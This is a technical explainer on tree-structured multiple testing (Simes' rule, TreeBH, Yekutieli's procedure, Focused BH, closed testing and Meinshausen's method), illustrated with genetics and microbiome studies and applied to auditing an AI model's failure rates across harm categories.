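Simes' rule adjusts the p-values from Hemerik's exercise, 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720, to 0.075, 0.0625, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.72. The parent's p-value is the smallest of these, 0.05. Bonferroni would give 0.075 because it uses only the smallest original p-value, while Simes' rule gives a lower result because three of the original p-values are fairly small.

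The multiplication reverses the BH thresholds, so the parent's p-value is the lowest level at which BH would reject at least one child. When all the children's nulls are true, the FDR equals the FWER, so BH at the 5% level rejects one or more of them at most 5% of the time. The parent's p-value is then 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, which makes the rule valid. This guarantee, like BH's, requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent.

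The parent's null hypothesis is that all its children's nulls are true, so if the parent's null is true, every null below it is true as well. For example, if each leaf's null is that its failure rate is at most 10%, the parent's null is that no leaf's rate exceeds 10%. A low failure rate in one leaf can't hide a high rate in another, because a large p-value for one leaf doesn't change the smallest p-value.

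A *test of equal rates* compares the leaves with each other, not with a limit. The auditor calculates the pooled failure rate and the number of failures each leaf would have at that rate. The auditor then squares the gap between each leaf's actual and expected failures, divides it by the variance expected from chance, and adds up the results. For leaves with 20, 5, 5, 10 and 10 failures per 100 prompts, the pooled rate is 10% and the variance is 100 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 9. The total is (10² + 5² + 5²) / 9 = 16.7. If all five leaves had the same true failure rate, the total would average about 4, and the p-value for 16.7 is 0.002.

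The table gives p-values for three sets of results, each with five leaves of 100 prompts. The limit is 10%.

| Failures in the five leaves | Pooled rate above the limit | Any leaf above the limit (Simes) | Unequal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13, 13 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 20, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 20, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

In the first row, the model does somewhat worse than the limit everywhere. The pooled test detects this, but Simes' rule misses it because no single leaf stands out. There is no reason to split the category, and the test of equal rates gives no evidence for a split. In the second row, one leaf is bad. Simes' rule detects it, but the test of equal rates has less power because it tests for every way the five leaves could differ. In the third row, the high and low leaves cancel out in the pooled rate, but both add to the evidence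 against equal rates.

Peterson, Bogomolov and colleagues (2015), in *Many Phenotypes Without Many False Discoveries*, prefer Simes' rule because it is easy to calculate, handles most common kinds of dependence and works well with BH. They suggest Fisher's rule, which combines all the p-values through their product, when the tests are independent and the effects may be small but widespread. In the first row, Fisher's rule would give a p-value of about 0.09, which is less than half the Simes value but still weaker evidence than the pooled test gives.

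Simes' rule does not suit the equal-leaves null because it can miss a difference between branches. Suppose a node has two branches, and the failure rate is 5% in every leaf of one and 15% in every leaf of the other. The node's null is false because the branches differ. But both children's nulls are true, because the leaves within each branch are equal, so combining the children's p-values would rarely lead to a rejection. An auditor who wants to report splits needs a separate test of equality at each node.

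### How to count errors in a tree

The value of the FDR depends on what the auditor counts as a finding. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017), an earlier version of Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues' 2021 paper, lists three options that Yekutieli had discussed. The *full-tree* FDR counts rejections at every level. The *level-restricted* FDR counts only those at one level, such as categories or leaves. The *outer-node* FDR counts only rejected nodes with no rejected node beneath them, which are the most specific findings.

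Bogomolov and colleagues add a fourth, the *selective* FDR. For the leaves, this is the expected value of an average taken over the flagged categories. Each flagged category contributes the share of its flagged leaves that are false, or zero if it has no flagged leaves.

Suppose an auditor flags categories A and C for having at least one leaf above the limit, and also flags five leaves in A and one in C. All the flags in A are correct, but no leaf in C is actually above the limit, so both flags there are wrong.

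| What the auditor counts | False findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Leaves | 1 of 6 | 1/6 |
| Full tree | 2 of 8 | 1/4 |
| Outer nodes | 1 of 6 | 1/6 |
| Leaves, selective | average of 0/5 and 1/1 | 1/2 |

One of the six reported leaves is wrong, and so is one of the two reported categories, so the audit's error rate is three times as high when counted by category. A developer who works through the six leaves one by one will waste a sixth of the effort, while a newspaper that reports "problems in two areas" will be wrong about one of them.

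The outer-node count happens to equal the leaf count here, but it can look much worse than the full-tree count. Katsevich and colleagues give a small example with six rejections, one of them false. Keeping only the outer nodes leaves three rejections, including the false one, so the false share doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. Narrow hypotheses are more often null than broad ones, and keeping only the narrowest findings tends to discard correct findings higher up. An auditor who runs BH on the whole tree and then reports only the most specific results therefore loses the guarantee.

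The outer-node count also treats a broad finding and a narrow one as one discovery each. Organ, Kenney and Gu (2026) object to this in *Setwise Hierarchical Variable Selection and the Generalized Linear Step-Up Procedure*. They study how to choose variables for prediction, where an analyst may know that one of several similar variables matters but not which. They count only the most specific findings, as in the outer-node FDR, but count a finding about a set of *k* variables as 1/*k* of a discovery.

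Suppose the auditor also flags category B, which has five leaves, but can't tell which leaf is responsible. This adds one finding to the outer-node count and 0.2 to the weighted count. If more data then identify the leaf, the outer-node count stays the same and the weighted count rises by 0.8. The weights also make a false finding count for less when it doesn't name a leaf. If the auditor had wrongly flagged C, which also has five leaves, without naming one, the false share for A and C would be 1/6 by outer nodes but only 0.2 / 5.2, or 4%, by weight. That may suit a team looking for places to investigate, but a false public claim about a whole category is more than a fifth as harmful as one about a leaf.

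The selective count gives each flagged category the same weight, no matter how many of its leaves the auditor flags. This protects topics with few findings more than treating all the leaves as one large family does. In a deeper tree, the auditor repeats the averaging at each level up to the root, so an error counts for more in a branch with few findings. In a four-level example from Bogomolov and colleagues, two families each have one false rejection out of two, but the error in the sparser branch has four times the weight of the other.

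The selective FDR is still an average across the flagged categories. At 5%, an audit that flags 20 categories could have only correct leaves in 19 of them and only false ones in the other. TreeBH, the testing procedure that Bogomolov and colleagues designed to control this rate, therefore does not give a separate guarantee for each category.

### Control among leaves does not carry up to categories

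An auditor could run BH on all the leaves at 5% and then list every category that contains a flagged leaf, but the 5% limit would not apply to that list. Peterson and colleagues showed this by simulating a genetic study of 3,000 variants and 100 traits, such as height. Variants correspond to harm categories here, and variant–trait pairs to leaves. Each of the 300,000 pairs was one hypothesis. Sixty variants each affected 25 traits, and the other 2,940 affected none.

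When Peterson and colleagues ran BH on all 300,000 hypotheses at 5%, it controlled the FDR for pairs but not for variants. If BH found all 1,500 real associations, an FDR of 5% would allow roughly 79 false ones. The real associations involve only 60 variants, but the false ones are scattered at random, nearly all among the 2,940 variants with no effect. The list of variants would then contain about 77 false discoveries and only 60 real ones.

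Even in a small audit, the share of false findings can be much higher among categories than among leaves. Suppose an auditor flags 40 leaves and two of the flags are false, which is 5%. If the 38 correct flags are in four categories and the two false ones are in two others, a third of the flagged categories are false.

Running BH separately within each variant was no better. Each variant with no effect then has a 5% chance of at least one false association, so 2,940 of them would produce about 147 false variants, more than twice the number of real ones. This method keeps the average false share low across all 3,000 variants, but only because most variants have no findings and count as zero. In an example from Peterson and colleagues, three of five families contain findings, and the average false share is 0.23 over all five but 0.39 over the three an analyst would report.

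The problem is worse when few categories contain real differences. Peterson and colleagues found that pooled BH fails for variants when only a small fraction of them have any effect, which is normal in genetics. If most harm categories have at least one leaf that is really above the limit, most false leaves will fall in categories that deserve a flag anyway. An auditor doesn't know in advance which situation applies, and results from a safe model, which has few real problems, are the most like the genetic data.

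Controlling the FWER across leaves also controls it across categories, provided the auditor flags a category only when one of its leaves is flagged. Every falsely flagged category then contains a falsely flagged leaf, so the chance of any false category is no greater than the chance of any false leaf. With 300,000 hypotheses, however, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00000017, which Peterson and colleagues consider too strict for an analyst who only wants to limit the share of false variants.

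They instead tested variants first, with p-values from Simes' rule, and then tested traits only within the variants that passed. On real data about flowering in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, with 216,130 variants and 23 traits, this found 131 variants and 174 variant-trait associations, compared with 139 variants and 161 associations from BH on all the pairs. Nobody knows which associations are real, so we can't tell which list is more accurate. The eight variants that dropped out had each been linked to a single trait, as you would expect from scattered false positives.

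## How do tree-structured false discovery rate procedures work?

Most tree procedures test broad groups of hypotheses first, then test individual hypotheses only within the groups that pass, as Peterson and colleagues did with genetic variants and traits. The procedures differ in how strictly they test the hypotheses within each group and in which error rate they limit.

### Yekutieli's procedure

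Yekutieli (2008) proposed a general method of this kind in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology*. The auditor applies BH at a chosen level *q* to the top family, such as the main harm categories. For each rejected hypothesis, the auditor applies BH at the same level to its children, and continues down the tree until no more hypotheses are rejected or no children remain. *Identifying significant gene-environment interactions using a combination of screening testing* describes one of Yekutieli's own examples, in which the top hypotheses concern whole chromosomes and the lower ones concern progressively smaller stretches of them.

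Each family has an FDR of at most *q*, but the FDR over the whole tree can be higher. If *D* is the number of rejections at all levels and *F* is the number of families tested, the approximate upper limit is

FDR over the whole tree ≈ *c* × *q* × (*D* + *F*) / (*D* + 1)

The constant *c* is below 1.44 and, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*, usually close to 1. Every family after the first is tested because of a rejection above it, so *F* can't exceed *D* + 1, and the fraction is always below 2. The FDR over the whole tree is therefore below 2.88*q*, whatever the tree's size or shape. An auditor who wants to keep it below 10% can run the procedure at *q* = 0.10 / 2.88, or about 3.5%.

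Some analysts assume that *c* is 1 and only halve the level. Bichat, Plassais and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies Has No Effect*, found that a software package for the procedure left out the factor of 1.44 and so reported an FDR that was too low.

Yekutieli's result requires a parent's p-value to be independent of its children's p-values. This condition fails if the auditor uses the same graded responses to test the self-injury category and then its cutting subcategory, because an unlucky batch of cutting prompts would raise both failure rates.

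The auditor could instead test the categories first and then write new prompts for the leaves of each rejected category. The new prompts would provide the independence that the proof requires, and the auditor wouldn't have to write any for the other categories. Geneticists sometimes search in a similar way. *Two-Stage Genome-Wide Search for Epistasis with Implementation to Recombinant Inbred Lines* describes a search that starts with widely spaced genetic markers and then tests more closely spaced ones near those that passed.

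### TreeBH

Bogomolov and colleagues designed TreeBH partly for studies that use the same data at every level of the tree. It controls the selective FDR, which averages the false share over the rejected groups. The basic version works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each leaf.
2. Use Simes' rule to combine the leaves' p-values into one for their parent, and repeat up the tree.
3. Apply BH at level *q* to the top family.
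4. Under each rejected hypothesis, apply BH to the children at a stricter level, and repeat down the tree.

The stricter level depends on how many hypotheses the auditor rejected on the way down:

level for a family = *q* × the product of (number rejected / number tested) over the families that contain its ancestors

Suppose the auditor rejects the hypotheses for two of four categories. The level for their children is *q* × 2/4, or half of *q*. If the auditor then rejects the hypothesis for one of five subcategories in one of those categories, the level for that subcategory's leaves is *q* × 2/4 × 1/5, or a tenth of *q*. In a branch where the auditor has rejected every hypothesis in every family so far, the level stays at *q*.

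The reduction compensates for selecting the most suspicious categories. Suppose the four categories are independent, *q* is 10%, and the auditor selects two of them. BH at 5% keeps the expected false share in each category to at most 5%, so the four shares add up to at most 20%. The selective FDR averages over the two selected categories, so it is at most 20% / 2 = 10%. If the auditor had tested the leaves at 10%, the same calculation would allow 20%. The full proof also allows the number of selected categories to vary between audits.

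### An example with 16 leaves

Suppose an auditor tests 16 leaves in four categories, with *q* at 10%. The null hypothesis for each leaf is that its failure rate is no higher than a limit that includes the tolerance. The null hypothesis for a category is that none of its leaves has a failure rate above that limit.

| Category | Leaf p-values | Simes p-value | BH threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
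| A | 0.001, 0.004, 0.028, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.025 | reject |
| C | 0.012, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.036 | 0.05 | reject |
| B | 0.02, 0.15, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.075 | keep |
| D | 0.10, 0.35, 0.55, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | keep |

A and C pass, so the auditor tests their leaves at 0.10 × 2/4 = 0.05. In A, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and the three smallest p-values pass. In C, the first threshold is 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, and only the leaf with a p-value of 0.012 passes. TreeBH therefore reports two categories and four leaves.

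Flat BH at 10% on all 16 leaves reports the same four and also the leaf in B with a p-value of 0.02. Its thresholds rise in steps of 0.10 / 16 = 0.00625. The B leaf passes because three leaves in A and C have smaller p-values, which makes its p-value the fourth smallest and its threshold 0.025. If its p-value had been the smallest of the 16, its threshold would have been 0.00625.

TreeBH can report the leaf in category B only if B passes first. The leaf's p-value of 0.02 is the smallest of four in the category, so Simes' rule multiplies it by four. The result, 0.08, is just above the third threshold of 0.075, so B does not pass. With a p-value of 0.018, B would have passed at 0.072. The level for all three rejected categories would then have risen to 0.075, and TreeBH would have reported the leaf in B too. The example therefore gives no strong reason to treat B as safe.

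TreeBH can also report leaves that flat BH misses. If the fourth p-value in A were 0.039 instead of 0.20, it would fall below its TreeBH threshold of 0.04 but above its flat BH threshold of 0.0375, so only TreeBH would report it. The three strong results in A help the fourth more among four siblings than in a list of 16.

Flat BH limits the expected share of false findings among rejected leaves to 10%, but gives no such limit for the list of categories A, B and C. TreeBH limits the expected share of false findings among rejected categories to 10%. It sets the same limit on the expected share among rejected leaves within a category, averaged over the rejected categories.

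Neither guarantee applies to the B leaf on its own. Singh and colleagues compared pairs of methods for RNA data. For some methods, the FDR was above the target among the findings that only one method in the pair had reported.

With Simes' rule and the same *q* throughout, TreeBH never rejects a category without also rejecting at least one of its leaves. A category's Simes p-value is the lowest level at which BH would reject any of its leaves. BH rejected C because its p-value was below 0.05, and the auditor then tested C's leaves at 0.05, so BH had to reject at least one of them. If the auditor had used a pooled test for C, TreeBH could have rejected C without rejecting any of its leaves.

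### Which tests can depend on one another?

The main proof for TreeBH assumes that the leaves' p-values are *positively dependent*. Roughly, when the p-value of a true null hypothesis is low, the other p-values must tend to be low too or be unaffected, so independent tests qualify. The proof also assumes that each parent's null hypothesis is that all its children's nulls are true, that every parent's p-value comes from Simes' rule, and that every level uses the same *q*. If the auditor combines p-values with a different rule, under which lowering a child's p-value never raises its parent's, the guarantee still holds for the leaves but may not hold for the categories.

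Separate sets of prompts with a fixed limit can plausibly meet this condition. A grader that is too strict everywhere would lower all the p-values together. But if the auditor compares each leaf with the rest of the items, one bad leaf makes the others look better, so the p-values can be negatively dependent.

Bogomolov and colleagues also give a version of TreeBH that is valid under any dependence. The auditor divides each family's level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, where *N* is the product of the family sizes along the path from the root to that family, including its own size. For a flat list, this is Benjamini and Yekutieli's adjustment. The category p-values must also be valid under any dependence. One option is to multiply the smallest leaf p-value in each category by the number of leaves in that category, which in this example gives the same four values as Simes' rule.

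The top family has four categories, so its level falls from 0.10 to 0.10 / 2.08 = 0.048, and only A passes. For the leaves in A, *N* is 4 × 5 = 20 and the sum is about 3.6. Their level is therefore 0.10 × 1/4 / 3.6, or about 0.007, and only the leaf at 0.001 passes. With the stronger guarantee, the procedure reports one leaf instead of four.

Bogomolov and colleagues think the adjustment is unnecessary for many kinds of dependence found in practice, because BH is robust and TreeBH performed well in their simulations. This seems reasonable for a screening audit with separate prompts in each leaf. If the auditor compares leaves with one another, simulations with the same overlaps as the audit's comparisons would be a better check than simulations based on genetics.

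### Counting rejections across branches

Lynch and Guo (2016) also test from the top down in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, but they put all the hypotheses at the same depth in one family, even if they have different parents. Rejections in one branch can then make it easier to reject hypotheses in another.

They have four procedures for different kinds of dependence. In the one for positive dependence, the threshold for a node depends on how many nodes and leaves are under it. For a leaf, the formula is simple:

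threshold = *q* × *r* / (number of leaves in the tree)

Here *r* is the number of rejections so far at all depths, including those the auditor is now making. This is the BH formula, except that *r* also includes rejected categories.

Lynch and Guo give an example with a root, two children and four leaves. With the false discovery rate limited to 5%, their procedure rejects the root and one child, whose two leaves have p-values of 0.03 and 0.05. Rejecting both leaves would bring the total to four rejections and set the threshold at 0.05 × 4 / 4 = 0.05. Both p-values meet that threshold, so the procedure rejects both leaves. Yekutieli's procedure must run at a level of 0.05 / 2.88 = 0.017 to keep the false discovery rate for the whole tree within 5%, and it rejects neither leaf.

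Lynch and Guo's most powerful procedure also requires the p-values at each depth to be independent of those at other depths. In simulations with 1,000 leaves, it sometimes had twice the power of Yekutieli's procedure. It kept the FDR under 5% even when they broke the independence assumption by giving every pair of tests the same correlation, either 0.25 or 0.75. But when a category's p-value is calculated from its own leaves, it depends on those leaves much more than on others, and using the same correlation for every pair doesn't reproduce that pattern.

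*A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses That Have a Branching Tree* (2019) presents a method that starts from the leaves instead and works up, and applies it to gut microbes in patients with ulcerative colitis and healthy people. Working upward suits an auditor who already has results for cutting, suicide and eating disorders and wants to know if they justify a claim about self-harm as a whole. It also means that a weak result for the whole category can't stop the auditor from testing its leaves.

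### Focused BH

The previous section noted that an auditor who runs BH on a whole tree and then keeps only the most specific findings loses the FDR guarantee. Focused BH, by Katsevich and colleagues, solves this by taking the later filtering into account. The auditor chooses a filter before seeing the results. For each possible cutoff *t*, the auditor collects every hypothesis with a p-value up to *t*, applies the filter and calculates

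estimated false share = (number of hypotheses in the tree) × *t* / (number left after filtering)

The auditor uses the largest cutoff whose estimate is at most *q* and reports the findings that remain after filtering. The estimate is the same as in BH, except that it divides by the number of findings after filtering instead of before. A filter that removes many findings therefore makes the cutoff stricter.

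The 20 hypotheses in the example are 16 leaves and four categories. Suppose the filter keeps a leaf only if its category is also rejected. At a cutoff of 0.036, six findings remain and the estimate is 20 × 0.036 / 6 = 0.12, which is too high. The largest cutoff that works is 0.012, which leaves category A and two of its leaves, for an estimate of 0.08.

If the filter keeps only the most specific findings, the cutoff rises to 0.02. Four leaves remain and the estimate is exactly 0.10. One of the four leaves is the leaf in B, because this filter doesn't require B itself to pass. Katsevich and colleagues proved that Focused BH with this filter controls the FDR on any tree if the p-values are positively dependent.

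The table compares the procedures on the example, each with a 10% limit on its own error rate. Yekutieli's guarantee would apply only if the p-values for the categories came from separate prompts.

| Procedure | Categories reported | Leaves reported | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat BH on the leaves | not tested | 3 in A, 1 in B, 1 in C | positive |
| TreeBH | A, C | 3 in A, 1 in C | positive |
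| TreeBH, adjusted version | A | 1 in A | any |
| Yekutieli, run at 3.5% | A | 2 in A | parents independent of children |
| Lynch and Guo, positive-dependence version | A | 2 in A | positive |
| Focused BH, parent must pass | A | 2 in A | positive |
| Focused BH, most specific only | none | 2 in A, 1 in B, 1 in C | positive |

The first two leaves in A appear in every report except the adjusted TreeBH's, which includes only one of them. Which leaves in B and C are reported depends on the procedure, so the auditor should choose the procedure and any filter in advance.

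### TreeBH in simulations and in biology

Bogomolov and colleagues simulated six top-level groups, each with six subgroups. In each group, five subgroups had two leaves and the sixth had 90. With every error rate set at 10%, TreeBH met all its targets and had the highest power for subgroups and leaves. Only flat BH clearly detected more top-level groups than TreeBH, but it doesn't control the FDR at that level.

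TreeBH did well because the simulation's structure favours a tree, with most of the small families consisting entirely of real effects or entirely of true nulls. Two real effects are easier to find in a family of two than in a single family of 100 leaves, where 90 may have no effect.

In another simulation, with 10,000 hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 20%, flat BH greatly exceeded the target for the broader groups. TreeBH performed best overall, although many of its advantages over other hierarchical methods were small. A third simulation used real genetic data to create realistic dependence among 8,713 variants, of which 50 had effects. TreeBH at least approximately met its targets and had about the same power as an older method with only two levels.

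Bogomolov and colleagues also applied TreeBH to real data on how genetic variants affect gene activity in 44 human tissues. The tree had variants at the top, then genes, then tissues. TreeBH selected about 45,000 variants, compared with 86,000 for BH on the pooled results, but it found an average of 5.4 tissues per variant–gene pair, compared with 3.5. Bogomolov and colleagues consider this more biologically plausible, because variants that affect nearby genes often do so in several tissues. However, this is limited evidence for the method, because TreeBH favours findings that cluster in the same branch.

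Their other study looked for gut bacteria linked to colorectal cancer in 177 samples. They tested 496 bacterial groups with a tree of eight levels and a target of 5%. TreeBH selected 19 groups in 17 species, and flat BH selected 33 in 24 species. Four of the TreeBH species were not on the BH list. Three of these had clear links to earlier findings on cancer or to the bacteria the original study focused on, and the fourth belonged to the same broad group of bacteria.

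A method with stricter levels can find species that flat BH misses because it makes comparisons within small families. With 33 rejections out of 496, the flat BH cutoff was 0.05 × 33 / 496, or about 0.003. A leaf with no siblings could pass TreeBH with a much higher p-value if most hypotheses in the families above it were rejected.

BH found 11 species that TreeBH did not, and 10 of them were labeled "Unknown". Bogomolov and colleagues see it as an advantage that TreeBH produces fewer findings that are hard to interpret. But they had put bacteria with missing names together in "Unknown" groups, and the bacteria in such a group may have little in common biologically. A real effect in such a mixed group gets less support from its siblings. A harm taxonomy with a large "other" category could have the same problem.

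### Two microbial trees, two rankings

*Leveraging the group structure of hypotheses for more powerful multiple testing* (Bogomolov and Nandi, 2025) compared several procedures on two trees of microbes. The null hypothesis for each group of microbes was that the group was equally abundant in all the environments sampled, such as soil, the sea and human skin. All the procedures except flat BH could report a group only if they also rejected the null hypothesis for every larger group containing it.

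The comparison included a weighted version of Focused BH developed by Bogomolov and Nandi. This version makes it easier to reject hypotheses in families that appear to contain many real effects. The table also includes DAGGER, a top-down method that allows overlapping groups.

| Procedure | Findings among 41 groups of Chlamydiae, FDR 20% | Findings among 3,261 groups of Actinobacteria, FDR 5% |
|---|---|---|
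| DAGGER | 18 | 86 |
| Yekutieli | 20 | 243 |
| Focused BH | 21 | 123 |
| Weighted Focused BH | 23 | 133 |
| Flat BH on every group | 29 | 1,013 |

Yekutieli's procedure found slightly fewer groups than Focused BH in the small tree, but almost twice as many in the large one. Bogomolov and Nandi explain that Focused BH corrects for every hypothesis in the tree, while Yekutieli's procedure corrects only within each family. The families in both trees had just two members.

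In the small tree, Focused BH could reject hypotheses with p-values up to 0.20 × 21 / 41, or about 0.10. Yekutieli's procedure, which was run at half the target FDR, had thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 in each pair. In the large tree, the Focused BH cutoff fell to 0.05 × 123 / 3,261, or about 0.002, while Yekutieli's thresholds for each pair were 0.0125 and 0.025.

AIR-Bench has 379 groups, so an audit using its categories could also face this problem. With ten findings and an FDR of 5%, the Focused BH cutoff would be 0.0013. For a family of five, Yekutieli's procedure run at level 0.017 would start with a threshold of 0.0035, even if the rest of the tree were much larger.

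Nobody knows which microbes really differ, so a procedure with more findings doesn't necessarily have more correct ones. The analysts calculated the abundance of each broad group by adding up its members, so the group's p-value is not independent of its members' p-values. Yekutieli's proof therefore doesn't cover these data. Neither does the proof for the most powerful of Lynch and Guo's procedures, which found 1,156 groups in the large tree at the 5% level. Lynch and Guo's version for positive dependence found 118, close to the result for Focused BH.

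Flat BH found the most groups in Bogomolov and Nandi's table, but in the large tree it also rejected all the broader groups for only 230 of its 1,013 findings. The 5% false discovery rate guarantee doesn't cover those 230 on their own.

### When does a tree help?

A tree increases power when real differences cluster in a few branches and are easy to detect in the broader groups. It also helps when the families are small compared with the whole tree. It reduces power when a real difference is isolated or when the test of its parent is weak.

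Bogomolov and Nandi simulated 50 broad groups with ten leaves each. When effects were stronger in the leaves than in the broad groups, the top-down methods often stopped too early, and weighted Focused BH found considerably more effects. The gap was much smaller when they combined each parent's p-value with those of its descendants. When effects were stronger in the broad groups and few leaves had real effects, combining the p-values often reduced power because leaves with no effect weakened the evidence for the parent.

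Bichat and colleagues found little benefit from trees in real data. They used Yekutieli's procedure with an evolutionary tree to test 97 types of bacteria from eight kinds of food, and found 28 that differed between foods, with an estimated FDR of 4%. Flat BH at the same FDR found 55. In the Chlamydiae data, Yekutieli's procedure found eight groups at the most specific level, with an estimated FDR of 32%. Flat BH at about the same FDR found 15.

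The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tree procedure because its estimated FDR of 32% is a worst-case limit, and the actual FDR may be much lower. But the limit also depends on what the auditor counts as a discovery. The analysts ran the procedure at *q* = 10%, which limits the FDR over the whole tree to 2.88*q*, or about 29%. When only the leaves count as discoveries, the limit can be higher because the number of families tested can be large compared with the number of discoveries.

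The choice of tree also affected how many differences the procedure found. Bichat and colleagues built another tree by grouping bacteria whose abundances rose and fell together. With this abundance tree, Yekutieli's procedure found 11 groups of Chlamydiae instead of eight, and 34 types of food bacteria instead of 28. One of the additional Chlamydiae groups was the only one in its evolutionary branch that differed between environments. In the evolutionary tree, the branch as a whole did not pass, so the procedure never tested that group. In the abundance tree, the group was next to similar soil bacteria, and all its ancestors passed.

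They also tested a different method in simulations, which adjusts each result towards those of its neighbours in the tree. They chose the bacteria with real effects at random, so the evolutionary tree had no information about where the effects were. Using that tree reduced the share of real effects detected by up to 15 percentage points compared with flat BH, and trees with randomly shuffled leaves did better than the evolutionary tree.

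An AI audit could have the same problem if its taxonomy doesn't match the model's weaknesses. Suppose a model fails mainly on requests placed inside long scenarios, and each harm category has one leaf with many such prompts. In a tree organised by topic, each bad leaf would be in a different category and have only normal siblings. A tree organised first by the form of the prompt would put the bad leaves in one branch, where a top-down procedure would be much more likely to find them.

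## Can testing from the top down rule out any false split?

TreeBH and similar procedures limit the expected share of false findings, so a report with 20 findings could easily include a false one. Even one may be too many if each finding leads directly to action, as when a developer withdraws a model from mental-health apps because an audit identified self-harm as its weak point. No test can rule out false findings, but some tree procedures limit the FWER, the probability of making any.

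### Weak and strong control

A procedure has *weak control* of the FWER at 5% if the chance of any false rejection is at most 5% when every null hypothesis is true. It has *strong control* if the same limit holds whichever null hypotheses are true. Bonferroni and Holm have strong control, while BH has only weak control.

Top-down testing has weak control even if the auditor tests every node at the full 5% level. The auditor tests the root first and stops if its null isn't rejected. When every null is true, a false rejection anywhere in the tree therefore requires one at the root, which has at most a 5% chance. Bowers, Kim and Chen (2026) simulated trees of this kind with up to 262,144 leaves in *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order*. The chance of a false rejection stayed at about 5%, within simulation error.

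The protection disappears once there is a real difference somewhere in the tree. Suppose a root has ten children, and the failure rate is above the limit in one child and exactly at the limit in the other nine. The root's null is false, and with enough data the auditor will almost always reject it. The auditor then tests all ten children at 5%, and nine of those nulls are true. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. More data won't help, because it only makes the auditor more likely to reject the root's null and go on to test the children.

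Bowers and colleagues call each of these nine a *boundary null*, a true null whose parent's null is false. In a tree where a true null at a node makes every null beneath it true, strong control only requires limiting errors at the boundary nulls. The auditor can't falsely reject a null further down without first falsely rejecting the boundary null above it.

### Closed testing and Hommel's method

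Closed testing, which dates from 1976, gives strong control for any set of hypotheses:

1. List every combination of the hypotheses. The null for a combination is that all the nulls in it are true.
2. Test each combination at 5%.
3. Reject an individual hypothesis only if the tests reject every combination that contains it.

The true nulls together form one of the combinations, and that combination is itself true. The auditor can reject a true null only by also rejecting this combination, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

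*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (Goeman and Solari, 2010) describes closed testing as a top-down procedure. The auditor starts with the combination of all the hypotheses and tests a smaller combination only after rejecting every larger one that contains it. This saves many tests, but the full list of combinations can still be very long. Ten subgroups have 1,023, and 40 have more than a trillion.

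Hommel's method, from 1988, is closed testing that uses Simes' rule to test each combination, with a shortcut that avoids going through the list. The auditor applies Simes' rule to all the p-values, then to all but the smallest, then to all but the two smallest, and so on, until the rule fails to reject. If *j* p-values remain at that point, the auditor rejects every hypothesis with a p-value of at most 0.05 / *j*. If the rule rejects every time, the auditor rejects all the hypotheses.

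With p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm's method rejects neither hypothesis because the smaller p-value exceeds 0.025. Hommel's method rejects both because Simes' rule gives the pair a p-value of 0.04 and each individual p-value is also below 0.05. However, Hommel's method requires the same dependence conditions as Simes' rule, while Holm's works under any dependence.

Closed testing can also show that a problem exists without showing where. In Hemerik's exercise, with p-values of 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720, Simes' rule rejects the combination of all five but not the four largest. The threshold for each individual hypothesis is then 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and none passes. An auditor could report that at least one of the five subgroups is above the limit, but not which one. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) builds an approach to exploratory analysis on results of this kind.

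Logical relationships between hypotheses can make the list of combinations to test much shorter. *HarmProfile*'s three self-harm subgroups give three pair nulls. Any two of them imply the third, so the only combination to test is that all three rates are equal. The auditor can test that null at 5% and, after rejecting it, test each pair at the full 5%. A stopping rule alone therefore gives strong control for three subgroups. It fails for four because two subgroups could share one rate and the other two a different rate, which would leave two true pair nulls under a false parent.

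### Dividing the allowance by size

Meinshausen proposed a simpler procedure for trees in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance* (2008). It was meant for regressions with many highly correlated variables, where an analyst can often show that a cluster matters but not which member of it. The auditor tests the root at the full level and continues only below rejected nodes, but at a level that shrinks with the size of the node:

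level for a node = FWER limit × (leaves under the node) / (leaves in the tree)

The table applies this to the example of 16 leaves in four categories, with the FWER limited to 10% to match the earlier FDR limit. The p-values above the leaves come from Simes' rule.

| Node | Leaves | Level | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 16 | 0.10 | 0.016 | reject |
| Category A | 5 | 0.031 | 0.005 | reject |
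| Category B | 4 | 0.025 | 0.08 | keep |
| Category C | 3 | 0.019 | 0.036 | keep |
| Category D | 4 | 0.025 | 0.40 | keep |
| Each leaf in A | 1 | 0.00625 | 0.001, 0.004, 0.028, 0.20, 0.60 | reject two |

The procedure reports category A and two of its leaves. TreeBH, with its FDR limits of 10%, reported A, C and four leaves.

Meinshausen's levels give strong control because no two boundary nulls share a leaf, so their levels can't add up to more than the limit. In the example with a root and ten children, if the children are equal in size, each gets a level of 0.005, so the nine true nulls have at most a 4.5% chance of producing a false rejection.

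This argument adds up the risks of individual tests, so it needs no assumption about how the tests depend on one another. An auditor can use the same graded responses for a category and its leaves, provided that each p-value is valid on its own. (A p-value from Simes' rule still needs independent or positively dependent leaves.)

Top-down testing can also work when a true null at a parent doesn't imply true nulls at its children. Wilson (2026), in *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling*, proves strong control for a more general version without using any logical link between parent and child. An auditor could therefore test pooled failure rates this way, or test two nulls at each node. Wilson tests two nulls per node for experiments on groups of people. The first concerns the average effect in the group, and the second concerns whether the effect differs between the node's two children.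 The procedure tests the children only after rejecting both.

### Passing on unused allowance

Wilson notes that only false rejections use up the error allowance, so after a correct rejection the auditor can still use that allowance elsewhere.

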